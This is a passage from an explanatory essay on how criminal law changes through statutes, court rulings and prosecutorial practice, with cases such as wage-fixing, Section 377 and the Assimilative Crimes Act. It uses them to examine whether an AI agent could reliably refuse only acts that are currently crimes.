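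In its *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2021), the US District Court for the Eastern District of Texas rejected the first argument because a wage is the price of labour. It cited a 1926 Supreme Court case in which shipowners had fixed sailors' pay. Arnold & Porter's *DOJ Defeats Motion to Dismiss in Precedent-Setting Criminal Wage-Fixing Case* (2021) reports that the court also found that the defendants had fair warning. On this reasoning, wage-fixing was a crime long before the Justice Department said it would prosecute it as one.

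Juries were less convinced, as two verdicts described by the law firm Wilson Sonsini show. They came on consecutive days in April 2022. A Texas jury acquitted Jindal and Rodgers of the conspiracy but convicted Jindal of obstructing the investigation. A Colorado jury acquitted the dialysis company DaVita and its former chief executive over no-poach agreements. The defendants admitted making the agreements, but the jury was not persuaded that these had ended meaningful competition for the employees. Two more prosecutions later ended in acquittals, one by a jury and one by a judge, and the department dropped a third.

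Wage-fixing remained illegal after the acquittals. In both cases the judge had already ruled that such agreements could be crimes, and the juries decided only that the government had not proved its case. An agent that learned the law from news reports could easily have concluded in 2022 that wage-fixing was legal.

In April 2025 a Nevada jury convicted Eduardo Lopez, who ran home nursing businesses in Las Vegas, of conspiring to cap nurses' pay and of fraud for hiding the investigation from the buyer of his company. In November he received 40 months in prison and a $550,000 fine for the two offences together. The US Department of Justice's *White-Collar Executive Incarcerated for Fixing Nurse Wages and Fraud* calls the verdict the department's first wage-fixing conviction, although a staffing company had pleaded guilty in 2022 to a similar charge involving school nurses.

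Lopez has appealed. Koenig (2026), in *DOJ Defends Nurse Wage-Fixing Conviction At 9th Circ*, reported in July that the Justice Department was defending how it had described a cooperating company's leniency deal at trial, and its use of a remark in which Lopez likened nurses to prostitutes. The Ninth Circuit seems not to have ruled by early December 2026. If Lopez wins on points like these, the court could overturn the verdict without deciding whether wage-fixing is a crime.

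The Nevada conspiracy began in March 2016, seven months before the announcement, and ran until May 2019. Suppose Lopez had used an agent to set nurses' pay in April 2016, and its developer had defined crimes as whatever prosecutors treat as crimes. The agent would have applied the pay cap and helped with a conspiracy that later sent Lopez to prison.

Reading the statute literally would cause the opposite problem. The Sherman Act's text makes any unreasonable restraint of trade a felony, so the agent might have to refuse to negotiate an exclusive supply contract that a court could one day find unreasonable, even though the department would treat it as a civil matter. Following the courts' list of per se violations is more sensible, but no court had ruled on a criminal wage-fixing charge before November 2021. Until then, the agent would have had to infer from older civil cases that the list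 included wage-fixing.

Pricing software may be the next area to move from civil to criminal enforcement. Mondaq's *DOJ Settlement With Agri Stats And Recent Speech Signal Heightened Scrutiny* describes a 2026 speech in which Daniel Glad, a senior official in the Justice Department's antitrust division, warned that rivals could face criminal charges if they knowingly pool confidential data and let a pricing algorithm use it to set their prices. The department has so far brought civil cases over such data sharing, against the rental software company RealPage and against Agri Stats, which collected data from meat processors.

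Suppose a hotel's pricing agent sends tonight's bookings to an outside service, which combines them with data from rival hotels and recommends a room rate of $210. Nobody at the hotel has spoken to a competitor. Whether this is a crime depends on whether the hotels have in effect agreed to coordinate, and the agent can see only its own side of the exchange. The Sherman Act contains nothing new that would help the agent decide. Glad's speech is a warning about how prosecutors read the Act, but a court may not accept that reading.

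## Who changes what counts as a crime, how often, and with how much notice?

Legislatures change the criminal law by passing statutes, as in Portugal and Australia, and voters change it by approving measures, as in Oregon in 2020. Courts reinterpret offences or strike them down. Ministers and agencies make orders under powers that the legislature has delegated, which is how Thailand restricted cannabis sales in 2025. Prosecutors can make a less visible change by using an existing statute in a new way. The US Justice Department, for example, began to prosecute wage-fixing under a statute from 1890 without any change in its text.

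Some changes to criminal law come with much less warning than others. A bill goes through public debate and usually takes effect weeks or months after it passes, but an executive order can take effect at once. When the US Treasury adds a company to its sanctions list, a wilful payment to that company can be a federal crime from the same day. An AI agent that lawfully paid the company's invoice on Monday may have to refuse an identical one on Tuesday.

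### Courts that reversed each other

Court rulings can also change the law overnight, and a higher court may undo the change years later. Section 377 of the Indian Penal Code, a colonial law from 1860, punished "carnal intercourse against the order of nature", which included sex between men, with up to life in prison. In July 2009 the Delhi High Court held that the section could not constitutionally apply to consenting adults in private. The Supreme Court overturned that ruling in December 2013, which made sex between men a crime again, and left any change to Parliament. In September 2018 a larger bench of the same court overruled the 2013 decision and made it lawful once more. Parliament did not amend Section 377 in that time.

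The 2018 ruling kept Section 377 in force for sex without consent. India then adopted a new penal code, which took effect on 1 July 2024 and has no equivalent section. The new code defines rape as an act by a man against a woman, so omitting Section 377 removed the main offence that covered the rape of a man. More general offences, such as causing hurt, still apply.

In Trinidad and Tobago, an appeal court restored similar offences almost seven years after a lower court had ruled against them. In April 2018 the High Court ruled in favour of Jason Jones, a gay activist who had challenged two sections of the Sexual Offences Act 1986 that criminalized anal sex and some other sexual acts between consenting adults. The Court of Appeal reversed that decision by two judges to one on 25 March 2025 (Global Voices, *A push for constitutional reform in Trinidad & Tobago*, 2025). The majority relied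 on a "savings clause" in the constitution, which shields laws that predate independence.

Parliament had passed the 1986 Act 24 years after independence, so the majority had to treat it as a continuation of a colonial statute from 1925. The law firm Travers Smith explains in *Pro Bono Spotlight* that the court therefore kept the offences only as far as they matched the older law. The court cut the maximum penalty for anal sex from 25 years in prison to five and excluded consenting female couples from the second offence. Anyone who read the 1986 Act in April 2025 would have found broader offences and harsher penalties than those in force.

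One question in the final appeal was whether the 1986 Act had re-enacted the old offences, according to the Judicial Committee of the Privy Council's *The Attorney General of Trinidad and Tobago and others v Jason Jones* (2026). The Privy Council, which sits in London and is still Trinidad's highest court, sided with Jones on 10 November 2026. Global Voices' *Trinbagonian Jason Jones wins landmark Privy Council judgement deeming ‘buggery laws’ unconstitutional* (2026) quotes the judges as saying that constitutional rights "develop over time". On that view, an offence can become invalid as society changes, without any new wording in the statute or the constitution. The judges gave only a provisional view on the remedy, so the exact order may still depend on written submissions.

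The New Indian Express' *Top UK appeals court rules gay sex not a crime* notes that the authorities had not enforced these laws in recent history, so an agent that inferred the law from arrests would have missed all three rulings. According to the article, courts in Antigua and Barbuda, St Lucia, Dominica and Barbados have also overturned such laws in recent years, but Jamaica, Grenada and St Vincent and the Grenadines still have theirs. An agent planning a gay couple's trip around the Caribbean would need to know the latest judgment on each island, regardless of whether it should follow an unjust law.

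### Abortion bans that waited for a judgment

A legislature can also pass a criminal law that takes effect only after a court acts. Thirteen US states had "trigger laws", abortion bans designed to take effect if the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade*, the 1973 decision that recognised a right to abortion. The court overturned it in *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization* on 24 June 2022.

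According to the public broadcaster KQED, the bans in Kentucky, Louisiana and South Dakota were due to start immediately, and those in Idaho, Tennessee and Texas after 30 days. But the 30 days ran from the court's judgment, which is separate from its opinion. The opinion gives the result and the reasoning, and the judgment is the final say in the case, according to the news site The 19th (2022). The Supreme Court normally issues its judgment about a month after the opinion, so that the losing side can ask it to reconsider. It issued the *Dobbs* judgment on 26 July, and the Texas ban took effect on 25 August.

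Suppose an agent scheduling appointments for a Houston clinic had counted 30 days from the news of the ruling. It would have applied the ban from 24 July, a month too early. Texas law already allowed private citizens to sue over most abortions after about six weeks of pregnancy, so an abortion at eight weeks could lead to a civil claim in July and a felony charge in September. Criminal charges may have been possible in July too, because the state's attorney general argued that prosecutors could immediately use a much older ban that the legislature had never repealed.

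Litigation made the dates even harder to follow. Louisiana's courts blocked and reinstated the state's ban twice in the five weeks after *Dobbs*. The law firm Reed Smith expected North Dakota's ban to start on 25 August. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2022) gave the date as 26 August and reported that a judge had put the ban on hold the day before. An agent that relied on either date alone would have treated abortion in North Dakota as newly criminal when the ban was not in force.

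### How many offences do governments create?

In 2006 the British newspaper The Independent claimed that Tony Blair's government had created 3,023 offences since 1997, or nearly one a day. *Frenzied Law Making* (Chalmers 2014) argues that this was a serious underestimate. Chalmers and Fiona Leverick searched all the legislation of two sample years and found 1,235 new offences applicable to England in the Blair government's first year, and 634 in the first year of the coalition that took office in 2010. *Patterns of Criminalisation 1951, 1997, 2010 and 2014* (Ainsley, Chalmers and Leverick) later reported 786 for a sample year starting in 1951 and 1,056 for 2014.

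The researchers counted a separate offence whenever a provision attached a punishment to a distinct act or omission. Other methods give very different totals. The Ministry of Justice counted only 175 new offences in England and Wales in the year to May 2011, according to the Law Gazette, a magazine for solicitors. Ainsley and colleagues say that the ministry's figures for roughly this period were too low.

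Their totals overstate how much the law changed for ordinary people. They counted 2,106 new offences across the UK in 2014, but 888 came from three sets of regulations on the slaughter of animals, for England, Wales and Northern Ireland. The three sets largely repeated each other, and one never came into force. Of the 2,106 offences, 91% applied only to people in a special capacity, such as slaughterhouse operators or the masters of ships. The other 185 applied to the general public.

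An AI agent is more likely than an ordinary person to encounter these offences, because businesses are among the most likely users of agents, and 60% of the 2014 offences that named a role applied to someone acting in the course of a business. Although an agent that orders stock for a florist will never need the slaughter regulations, the same underlying model may also be working for an abattoir and a shipping line. Its developer therefore cannot ignore an offence because few people could commit it.

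Ministers created 92% of 2014's new offences through statutory instruments, which are rules they make under powers in an Act of Parliament. Some of these offences carried up to ten years in prison. An agent that read every new Act but no statutory instruments would have missed that 92%.

The best-known count of US federal crimes comes from critics who think there are too many. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, worked on it with the Mercatus Center, a research centre that favours free markets. *Count the Code* (Canaparo, McLaughlin and colleagues, 2022) compares Congress on its first page to the emperor Caligula, who posted tax laws too high for people to read.

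Researchers wrote a program to search the US Code, the collection of general federal statutes, for 12 phrases such as "shall be punished". To test it, they read 100 sections it had selected and 100 it had not. Of the selected sections, 98 created a crime and two created only a civil penalty. None of the unselected sections created a crime. The program found 1,111 sections that created at least one crime in 1994 and 1,510 in 2019, an increase of 36%. From a sample, the researchers estimated that the 1,510 sections contained 5,199 separate crimes.

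The growth looks less alarming because most of it came early. Of the 399 additional sections, 231 appeared between 1994 and 1996. The total then rose by 168 over 23 years, or about seven a year. The estimated number of crimes also rose by 36%, from 3,825, but this is not independent evidence of growth. The estimate equals 3.44 crimes per section in both years, which suggests that Canaparo and colleagues used the same average for both.

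Their count excludes crimes in federal regulations, so it understates how much federal criminal law exists. But it overstates how much conduct became criminal for the first time, because federal crimes almost entirely overlap with state crimes, as *The Structure of Criminal Federalism* points out. When Congress made carjacking a federal crime in 1992, every state already punished robbery. An agent that refuses to help with crimes would have refused to help with a carjacking before and after that change.

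### Removing crimes in bulk

Governments also remove offences in batches. Italy did so with two legislative decrees that took effect on 6 February 2016. Decree 7 turned several crimes, including insulting someone and forging a private document, into civil wrongs. The victim can sue for damages, and the judge can also order the wrongdoer to pay a penalty to the state.

Decree 8 mainly applied a general rule that turned offences punishable only by a fine into administrative offences, except for most of those in the penal code and those in a list of statutes on subjects such as food and workplace safety. The decree does not list every offence it changed, so there is no simple total to compare with the British and American counts. To find out whether an offence had changed, an agent would have had to look up its penalty and check the exceptions.

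Some of the new administrative penalties were harsher than the old criminal ones. For a first offence of driving without a licence, the decree replaced a criminal fine of at most about €9,000 with an administrative fine of up to €30,000. Under the decree, employers who deduct social security contributions from their workers' pay and keep the money now commit a crime only if the amount exceeds €10,000 a year. A payroll agent that refuses only crimes could therefore help an Italian employer keep €9,000 of its workers' contributions.

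India has removed offences on a larger scale. Its first Jan Vishwas Act, in 2023, changed 183 provisions in 42 Acts, according to *Jan Vishwas (Amendment of Provisions) Act, 2026*, an analysis by the Indian research institute IMPRI. News On AIR's *Rajya Sabha passes Jan Vishwas (Amendment of Provisions) Bill, 2026* reported that the successor would amend 784 provisions in 79 Acts and decriminalize 717 of them. PRS Legislative Research's *Bill Summary* counts 80 Acts. It gives the example of making or selling cosmetics in breach of the Drugs and Cosmetics Act, for which the bill replaces a criminal penalty that could include prison with a civil one.

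The government counts about 7,305 offences in India's central laws. If each provision corresponds to one offence, the 2026 Act affects roughly a tenth of them. But the other 67 provisions only had their penalties adjusted, and repealing a provision does not always change what is a crime. For example, the 2023 Act deleted a ban on offensive online messages that the Supreme Court had already struck down in 2015.

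Parliament passed the 2026 bill within a week of its introduction, and the president assented on 7 April. Assent did not immediately decriminalize the 717 provisions. Lexplosion's *Jan Vishwas (Amendment of Provisions) Act, 2026 receives assent* explains that the government chooses when the Act takes effect and can set different dates for different laws. An agent that updated its list of crimes on 7 April would have dropped offences that were still in force.

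### The crimes people agree about

Most of the offences in these counts concern regulated activities. Murder and robbery are far more stable, possibly because people agree more about them. In *Concordance and Conflict in Intuitions of Justice*, Robinson and Kurzban (2007) asked 64 people to rank 24 short descriptions of conduct by how much punishment the person in each deserved. The descriptions ranged from taking two pies home from an all-you-can-eat buffet to murder.

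Robinson and Kurzban measured agreement with Kendall's W, a statistic that is 1 if everyone gives the same order and close to 0 if the orders are unrelated. It was 0.95, and 0.88 when 246 people did a similar task online. They conclude that people across demographic groups and cultures share intuitions about physical aggression, taking things without consent, and deception in transactions. Agreement fell sharply for conduct outside this core, such as drug offences and prostitution.

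A high W shows that people rank the descriptions in a similar order, not that they agree on what should be a crime. Two people could rank all 24 identically even if one wants to punish every act and the other wants to leave the five mildest to the civil courts. The acts also vary widely in seriousness, which makes agreement easier, since almost anyone would rank murder above taking pies. Robinson says in *Judgments about Justice as a Human Universal* that people agree on relative blameworthiness, not on the exact sentence.

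Critics also doubt how far people agree about core offences. Braman, Kahan and Hoffman (2010) reply in *A Core of Agreement* that the method deliberately left out the contested aspects of these offences. For example, most people condemn a killing for money, but they may disagree about a man who shoots and kills a fleeing intruder.

The law has changed whom an offence protects even when people widely agreed that the act was wrong. English law treated rape as a serious crime for centuries but held that a husband could not rape his wife. The House of Lords, then the highest court, abolished that exception in 1991.

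The evidence still gives some support to a crime-only rule. Drug possession, same-sex conduct and price-fixing have moved in and out of the criminal law, and all three are outside or near the edge of Robinson and Kurzban's core. Wage theft and fraud are closer to the core because they involve taking or deception. Much of that conduct was already a crime before the recent reforms, although some deliberate underpayment in Australia was only a civil matter until 2025.

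### How much notice do people get?

The table gives the time between the day a change was settled and the day it took effect. A change made by statute is normally settled on the day the statute becomes law, and one made by a court ruling on the day of the decision.

| Change | Event that settled it | In effect | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK offence of failing to prevent fraud | Royal assent, 26 October 2023 | 1 September 2025 | 676 days |
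| Australian federal wage theft offence | Royal assent, 14 December 2023 | 1 January 2025 | 384 days |
| Oregon's House Bill 4002, which made drug possession a misdemeanour again | Governor's signature, 1 April 2024 | 1 September 2024 | 153 days |
| Oregon's Measure 110, which decriminalized possession | Vote, 3 November 2020 | 1 February 2021 | 90 days |
| Texas's triggered abortion ban | Supreme Court judgment, 26 July 2022 | 25 August 2022 | 30 days |
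| Italy's Decree 8 | Publication, 22 January 2016 | 6 February 2016 | 15 days |
| Louisiana's triggered abortion ban | Supreme Court ruling, 24 June 2022 | 24 June 2022 | None |
| Return of Section 377 in India | Supreme Court ruling, 11 December 2013 | 11 December 2013 | None |
| Return of the Trinidad offences | Court of Appeal ruling, 25 March 2025 | 25 March 2025 | None |
| India's 2026 Jan Vishwas Act | President's assent, 7 April 2026 | Dates the government chooses | Varies |

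The length of notice for the Texas abortion ban depends on where the count starts. The governor signed the ban on 16 June 2021, 435 days before it took effect, but nobody could have known the effective date then. The notice was 62 days counting from the *Dobbs* opinion and 30 days counting from the judgment.

Companies got the longest notice, for offences that required them to change procedures or payroll. People whose private conduct became criminal again in India and Trinidad got none. They could have known that an appeal was pending, but not how or when the court would decide it. The Privy Council gave judgment in Jones's case four months after its hearing.

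An AI agent that learns of a new crime a month late may spend that month helping people commit it. This is a bigger problem than learning late of a decriminalization, which leads the agent to refuse some orders it could have carried out. A developer that plans for delays in legal updates should therefore prioritize pending changes that could create or restore a crime.

### Can a change reach back to earlier conduct?

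Article 15 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a United Nations treaty, sets three rules for applying changes in criminal law to past acts. A state may not convict someone for an act that was not a crime under national or international law when the person did it. It may not impose a heavier penalty than the one that applied at that time. If the law later provides for a lighter penalty, the offender must benefit from it. The article makes an exception for acts that were already criminal under general principles of law recognised by the international community.

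The first two rules protect someone whom Oregon police caught with half a gram of heroin on 31 August 2024. Possession was still a violation that day, so a court that heard the case in October could not treat it as a misdemeanour. But if the person still had the heroin on 1 September, possessing it that day was a crime.

Countries apply the third rule differently. Italy's Decree 8 also covered earlier conduct, capped the new penalty for that conduct at the old law's maximum, and required courts to revoke final convictions. Germany's Cannabis Act cancelled unserved sentences for possession that the act had made lawful. The United States refused to accept the third rule when it ratified the covenant in 1992, because its courts generally apply the penalty in force at the time of the offence.

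Court rulings fit these rules less neatly, because a court that overrules an earlier decision usually treats its new reading as what the law meant all along. After the 2013 ruling in India, it was unclear whether prosecutors could charge men for acts they had done while the 2009 ruling stood. In England, two men challenged their convictions for raping or trying to rape their wives, because the old marital exception had still appeared to protect them when they acted. The European Court of Human Rights rejected their complaints in 1995, reasoning that courts had been narrowing the exception for years, so the men could have foreseen its end.

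Someone checking whether an agent followed a crime-only rule should apply the law in force when the agent acted. An agent in Portland that helped its principal move half a gram of heroin in January 2021 broke the rule, even if the check took place in March, after Measure 110 had taken effect. If it did the same in March 2021, it complied, and the return of the criminal penalty in 2024 does not change that. The lighter-penalty rule does not affect either answer, because it limits how a state punishes a person for an old offence, while the check is about whether the agent obeyed the instructions it had at the time.

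When a court has since changed its reading of the law, a reviewer checking an agent's past action has to separate what the law was from what the agent could have known. Suppose an agent in Delhi in 2010 helped two men rent a flat together, after reading the High Court's ruling. If the Supreme Court's 2013 decision stated what the law had always been, the men's relationship was criminal throughout, but the agent had followed the highest ruling then available. On the same reasoning, the 2018 decision would mean the relationship had never been criminal, but it would not change what the agent could have known in 2010. To establish that years later, the reviewer would need a record of when the agent acted and which statutes and judgments it had consulted.

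## What happened when one law was tied to whatever another law currently makes criminal?

Under a crime-only rule, criminal law determines what an AI agent refuses. The US Congress made a similar link in 1825, when it used state criminal law to decide what would count as a crime on federal land such as forts and dockyards. The statute, now called the Assimilative Crimes Act, first applied state law as it stood on one fixed date. Over the next 123 years, Congress moved to applying state law as it stands on the day of the conduct.

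A federal enclave is land under the federal government's own jurisdiction. Congress has written statutes for the most serious crimes there, including murder, robbery and arson, but not for most minor ones. Under the Assimilative Crimes Act, if no federal statute punishes what someone did on a military base but the surrounding state would, the person is guilty of a federal offence and faces a similar punishment. According to *Assimilative Crimes Act, 18 U.S.C. § 13*, a page of the Justice Department's manual for prosecutors, these cases enforce federal law, which takes its details from state law.

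### From a fixed reference to a moving one

The 1825 Act did not specify whether it covered crimes that a state created later. That question reached the U.S. Supreme Court in *United States v. Paul*. A grand jury had indicted James Paul for third-degree burglary, which included breaking into a shop to steal, over an incident in 1830 at West Point, an army post in New York. New York had created that offence in 1829, four years after the Act. The court heard no argument and ruled in a single sentence that the Act covered only the state laws in force when Congress passed it.

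Congress could then keep up with changes in state law only by passing the Act again. The U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Sharpnack* (1958) lists new versions in 1866, 1874, 1898, 1909, 1933, 1935, 1940 and 1948. The first came 41 years after the original Act, and two later ones each came 24 years after the previous version.

The intermediate versions, from 1933 to 1940, adopted state laws as they stood on a recent date, but only for as long as the state kept those laws in force.

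| Version of the Act | State creates a new crime | State repeals a crime |
|---|---|---|
| 1825 to 1909 | Not covered until the next version | Still covered until the next version |
| 1933 to 1940 | Not covered until the next version | Dropped at once |
| 1948 onwards | Covered at once | Dropped at once |

The halfway stage protected defendants from federal prison for anything the state had stopped punishing. It would be a poor design for an AI agent, because the agent would keep helping with newly criminalized acts until its next update.

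In 1948 Congress dropped the dates from the Act and referred instead to state laws "in force at the time of such act or omission". According to an official note on the revision, this meant Congress would not have to amend the Act periodically to keep up with state law.

### Had Congress given its job to the states?

The new wording came before the Supreme Court after prosecutors charged a man named Sharpnack with sex crimes involving two boys at Randolph Air Force Base in Texas. The alleged acts took place in 1955 and the Texas statutes dated from 1950, so the charges depended on the federal law adopting state laws passed after it. A federal district judge dismissed the charges, reasoning that adopting future state laws unconstitutionally delegated Congress's legislative power to the states.

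The Supreme Court reversed that decision in January 1958. Justice Harold Burton's majority opinion reasoned that Congress may write a criminal code for each enclave, including by copying the state's. If it can copy the code once, it can do so again every year or every day. A statute that adopts state law as it changes has the same result as daily copying, so Burton called it a "deliberate continuing adoption" by Congress rather than a delegation. Congress also kept the power to exclude any state law it disliked. Burton cited other federal statutes that depended on future state law, including a 1913 Act that banned shipping alcohol into a state in violation of that state's law. The court had already applied that Act to a prohibition statute that West Virginia passed after the Act.

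Justice William Douglas dissented, joined by Justice Hugo Black. He accepted that Congress could adopt existing state laws in bulk without listing them. He thought it could even adopt a state's speeding laws as they changed, because Congress would have settled the basic policy and left only the details to the state. But he objected that the 1948 Act set no policy at all. Any law a state might pass on usury, or to require racial segregation on buses, would become federal criminal law on the base although it could never have won a majority in Congress. Douglas argued that someone facing prison was entitled to Congress's own judgment on whether the law fitted federal policy.

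Burton's comparison with daily copying is not quite right, because a Congress that had to vote every day could reject a new state crime by doing nothing, whereas under the 1948 Act it has to pass a statute to keep one out. But Douglas's alternative offered defendants little more protection in practice. Each earlier version of the Act had adopted the criminal codes of every state at once, and Burton acknowledged that Congress had adopted these laws not mainly because it had examined each one.

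The constitutional objection does not apply to a company that writes instructions for its own AI agent, since the company has no legislative power to give away, but Douglas's practical worry does. A developer that ties refusals to whatever is currently criminal agrees in advance to refusals it has not reviewed, and some will come from laws it would have rejected. An agent in India with such a rule would have adopted the renewed ban on sex between men on the day of the 2013 ruling. The developer could keep the power to exclude particular laws, as Congress did, but someone would have to read the new laws to know when to use it. Whether an agent should obey such laws anyway because an elected legislature passed them is a separate question about democratic legitimacy.

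### Why the Act stopped covering traffic offences

Tying the law to states' current criminal law solved the problem in Paul's case. The law still didn't cover conduct that a state had decriminalized but continued to prohibit.

In 1971 Wisconsin made most traffic offences civil violations, punished by a money penalty called a forfeiture. Until then, the same driving could be a crime under a state statute and a civil matter under a town's matching ordinance, and legislators wanted one system for both. By the 1990s a first offence of drunk driving carried a forfeiture of $150 to $300 and could not lead to jail, while a second was a crime.

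Most courts read the Assimilative Crimes Act as covering only crimes, although it refers to conduct that is "punishable" under state law and a civil penalty is arguably a punishment. In 1979 the Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld a drunk-driving conviction from the Norfolk Naval Station in Virginia. But it held that prosecutors should not have also charged the driver with refusing a breath test, which Virginia's highest court had treated as a civil matter.

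Hawaii's speeding law produced the best-known cases. In *US v. Carlson*, the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii upheld the conviction of Eric Carlson, who was fined $11 for driving 36 miles an hour in a 25 zone at Schofield Barracks, an army base. The Ninth Circuit reversed the conviction in 1990 because Hawaii did not consider speeding a crime. It then did the same that year for Randall Jansen, who had been fined $21. The Ninth Circuit's *United States v. Jefferson* (1991) extended the reasoning to six people who had driven on a base without insurance.

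Drunk driving was a harder test because the conduct is so dangerous. In the Seventh Circuit's *United States v. Devenport* (1997), military police at Fort McCoy in Wisconsin had arrested Bradley Devenport, a first offender, with a breath-alcohol level above the legal limit. The government argued that first and repeat offenders do the same thing, so the difference mattered only for sentencing. The court disagreed, because Wisconsin's legislators had clearly chosen to make the first offence civil, and that choice affected a defendant's procedural rights, such as which rulings they could appeal after pleading guilty.

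A federal judge in Wisconsin had reached the opposite result in 1988, reasoning that if the Act did not cover a first offence, a driver caught drunk on the base would have no recorded offence, and the next time would count as a first offence too. The same person could then drive drunk there repeatedly without penalty.

### How the Defense Department filled the gap

By the time of that ruling, the Defense Department had written a separate rule. In March 1981 the General Services Administration, which manages federal property, delegated power over traffic on military bases to the Secretary of Defense. The department used that power in a directive dated 2 November, *Enforcement of the State Traffic Laws on DoD Installations* (1981). A month later it published the same policy as a regulation, Part 210 in the Code of Federal Regulations, *Enforcement of State Traffic Laws on DoD Installations*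 (1981), which was still in force in July 2026. The regulation adopts state traffic laws "that are now or may hereafter be in effect", but only those that the Assimilative Crimes Act cannot cover.

Part 210 therefore also changes when a state's traffic law changes, but it covers all of that law, so a state that reclassifies speeding no longer creates a gap. The court in Devenport's case cited a companion regulation when it explained that first-time drunk drivers on bases could still face prosecution.

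The rule worked only if prosecutors invoked it. In *United States v. Jansen*, the Ninth Circuit could not use it to uphold the conviction because the government had not raised it at trial.

The repair also did not reproduce state law exactly. Part 210 caps the penalty at a $50 fine, 30 days in jail, or both. A first-time drunk driver in Wisconsin in 1997 risked jail inside Fort McCoy but not outside it, though the maximum fine was lower inside. For conduct that was still a crime under state law, the Act could be much harsher than Part 210. Martin Adams pleaded guilty to drunk driving and driving on a suspended or revoked licence at Kirtland Air Force Base in New Mexico, where both were crimes. He argued that the Defense Department's limits should apply, but the Tenth Circuit (1998) upheld his sentence under the Act of 300 days in jail, two years' probation and $1,050 in fines.

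In 1996, Congress raised the maximum fine to match that for a similar offence under the state's "criminal or civil law". According to the Justice Department's legal opinion *Authority for Military Police to Issue Traffic Citations to Motorists* (2000), the Defense Department had asked for new legislation after courts refused to apply the Act to offences that were not crimes. Yet in July 2026, Part 210 still gave the old $50 limit from 1981, even though it applied current state traffic law. The companion regulation, *Traffic Supervision* in the Code of Federal Regulations, leaves the fine to the local magistrate.

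Part 210 covers only military installations, so other federal land needs its own rules. Neither Part 210 nor the Act allows federal courts to enforce state traffic law on land that the government owns but has no legislative jurisdiction over. The borrowed law's own definitions can also prevent it from applying. Claims Journal's *Judges Dismissing Maryland Traffic Violations On Federal Properties* (2006) reported that federal judges that year threw out routine traffic cases from an air force base, a naval hospital and a research centre because of how Maryland defined a public highway.

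### Applying the precedent to an AI agent

The traffic cases show how a crime-only rule would work when a state relabels conduct. Suppose an AI agent is driving a delivery van in Hawaii in 1990, and its principal tells it to do 36 miles an hour in a 25 zone. Under this rule, the agent can obey on a public road, where speeding is a civil violation. It must refuse at Schofield Barracks, where Part 210 makes speeding a federal offence punishable by jail, even though the danger to a pedestrian is the same in both places.

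A developer could copy the Defense Department's repair by adding whole areas of law to the crime-only rule. The agent would then refuse all crimes and any breach of traffic, wage or competition law, criminal or not. If the rule covered wage law, the payroll agent in Sydney would have refused to round down the café workers' hours in December 2024 as well as in January 2025. But someone has to notice each gap first, and the Defense Department's rule came ten years after Wisconsin changed its law.

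An agent deciding whether to refuse has an easier task than a court in one respect, because it needs to know only whether the conduct is a crime, not the punishment. Adams had already pleaded guilty, and his appeal was about which law set his sentence.

Choosing which law applies is harder for an AI agent than it is under the Act. A military base normally lies in one state, so the Act borrows a single state's criminal code. The Act also gives federal law priority, applying state law only where Congress has not punished the conduct. A crime-only rule doesn't identify a single code or an order of priority unless the developer adds them, which was the difficulty at the Denver cannabis shop.

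Burton thought that state law adopted by reference was "as definite and as ascertainable" as the state law itself. Its wording was, but later cases show that a person could know a state's law perfectly and still not know whether the Act covered it. Courts disagreed for years about civil offences. The Ninth Circuit also excluded state crimes that merely enforce a regulatory scheme, a distinction the Seventh Circuit found unhelpful for traffic laws.

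Courts can tolerate this uncertainty because they apply the Act after the event. The judges in Devenport's case had his breath test and knew which stretch of road he was on and that it was a first offence. Even so, a magistrate judge and a district court both decided that the Act applied before the appeals court held that it did not. In the early 1970s, prosecutors mistakenly used the Act for about a year against drivers on bases in Washington, D.C., until the US attorney there concluded that it did not apply in the capital.

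Prosecutors can drop a doubtful case and an appeals court can overturn a conviction, but an agent has to decide before it acts, often with fewer facts. A later ruling cannot undo a completed payment or journey. A developer therefore has to tell the agent what to do when it cannot work out whether something is a crime, which the Act leaves to the courts to decide.

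## Can an AI agent keep track of what is a crime today?

An AI agent that must refuse whatever is currently a crime has to find the law in force before it acts, perhaps hundreds of times a day, and then obey it. Researchers tested both abilities in 2025 and 2026 and found that language models often fail at each.

### Five steps to a decision

On Monday 30 December 2024, the manager of the Sydney cafés tells the payroll agent to round down everyone's hours in the payment due on Friday. The table shows what the agent has to work out and where it is most likely to make a mistake.

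| Step | In this case | Likely error |
|---|---|---|
| Fix the place and date of the act | Sydney, 3 January 2025, when the wages are due | Using the date of the order or the location of a server |
| Find the provision | Section 327A of the Fair Work Act, an employment statute | Searching only the criminal code |
| Check commencement and repeal | In force since 1 January 2025 | Counting from December 2023, when the amending act received assent |
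| Classify the breach | A crime if the company intends to underpay, otherwise a civil matter | Treating every heavy penalty as criminal, or every fine as civil |
| Act, ask or refuse | Ask whether the manager knows about the shortfall, and refuse if the order stands | Guessing the missing facts |

If an agent has a 95% chance of getting each of five steps right, and its errors are independent, it gets all five right about 77% of the time. These figures are illustrative, and some mistakes would still lead to the right answer.

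It can be hard to decide which place's law applies even when everyone's location is known. Kolt and colleagues list several candidates, including where the system operates and where its servers, its developer, its user or the people it affects are located. They suggest using location data and any agreement that names the governing law. Such an agreement can settle which law applies to a contract dispute, but it usually can't exempt the parties from local criminal law.

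At the last step, O'Keefe and colleagues expect an agent to judge whether an action carries an "undue risk" of breaking the law. They think consulting human lawyers on every legal question would make the agent much less efficient. They also discuss having the agent predict what a court would decide.

The agent needs to know who can answer each question. The café manager can say whether the underpayment is deliberate, but is a poor source on whether deliberate underpayment is a crime, and has a reason to give a convenient answer. A lawyer can say whether it is a crime, but might not be able to answer before Friday.

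### What developers tell their models about illegal acts

A developer can supply the law to an agent by training the agent on it, by referring to it in a written specification, or by having the agent retrieve current legal texts when it acts. Writing a specification is the simplest of these, and the largest developers already have one.

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company's models should behave. In *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, the blogger thezvi lists "Comply with applicable laws" among the rules in the February 2025 version that rank above instructions from developers and users. In the 27 October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) tells the model to follow instructions except in "specific categories that require refusal or safe completion". It describes harmful instructions by the harm they could do, such as self-harm or violence.

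Anthropic's equivalent, *Claude's constitution* by Askell and Carlsmith, relies more on the model's judgment. It bars businesses that use Claude from making it act illegally against their own users, and its examples include violations of consumer protection law, many of which are civil rather than criminal. The 2023 constitution drew some of its principles from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service, according to Kolt and colleagues, but the revised one does not.

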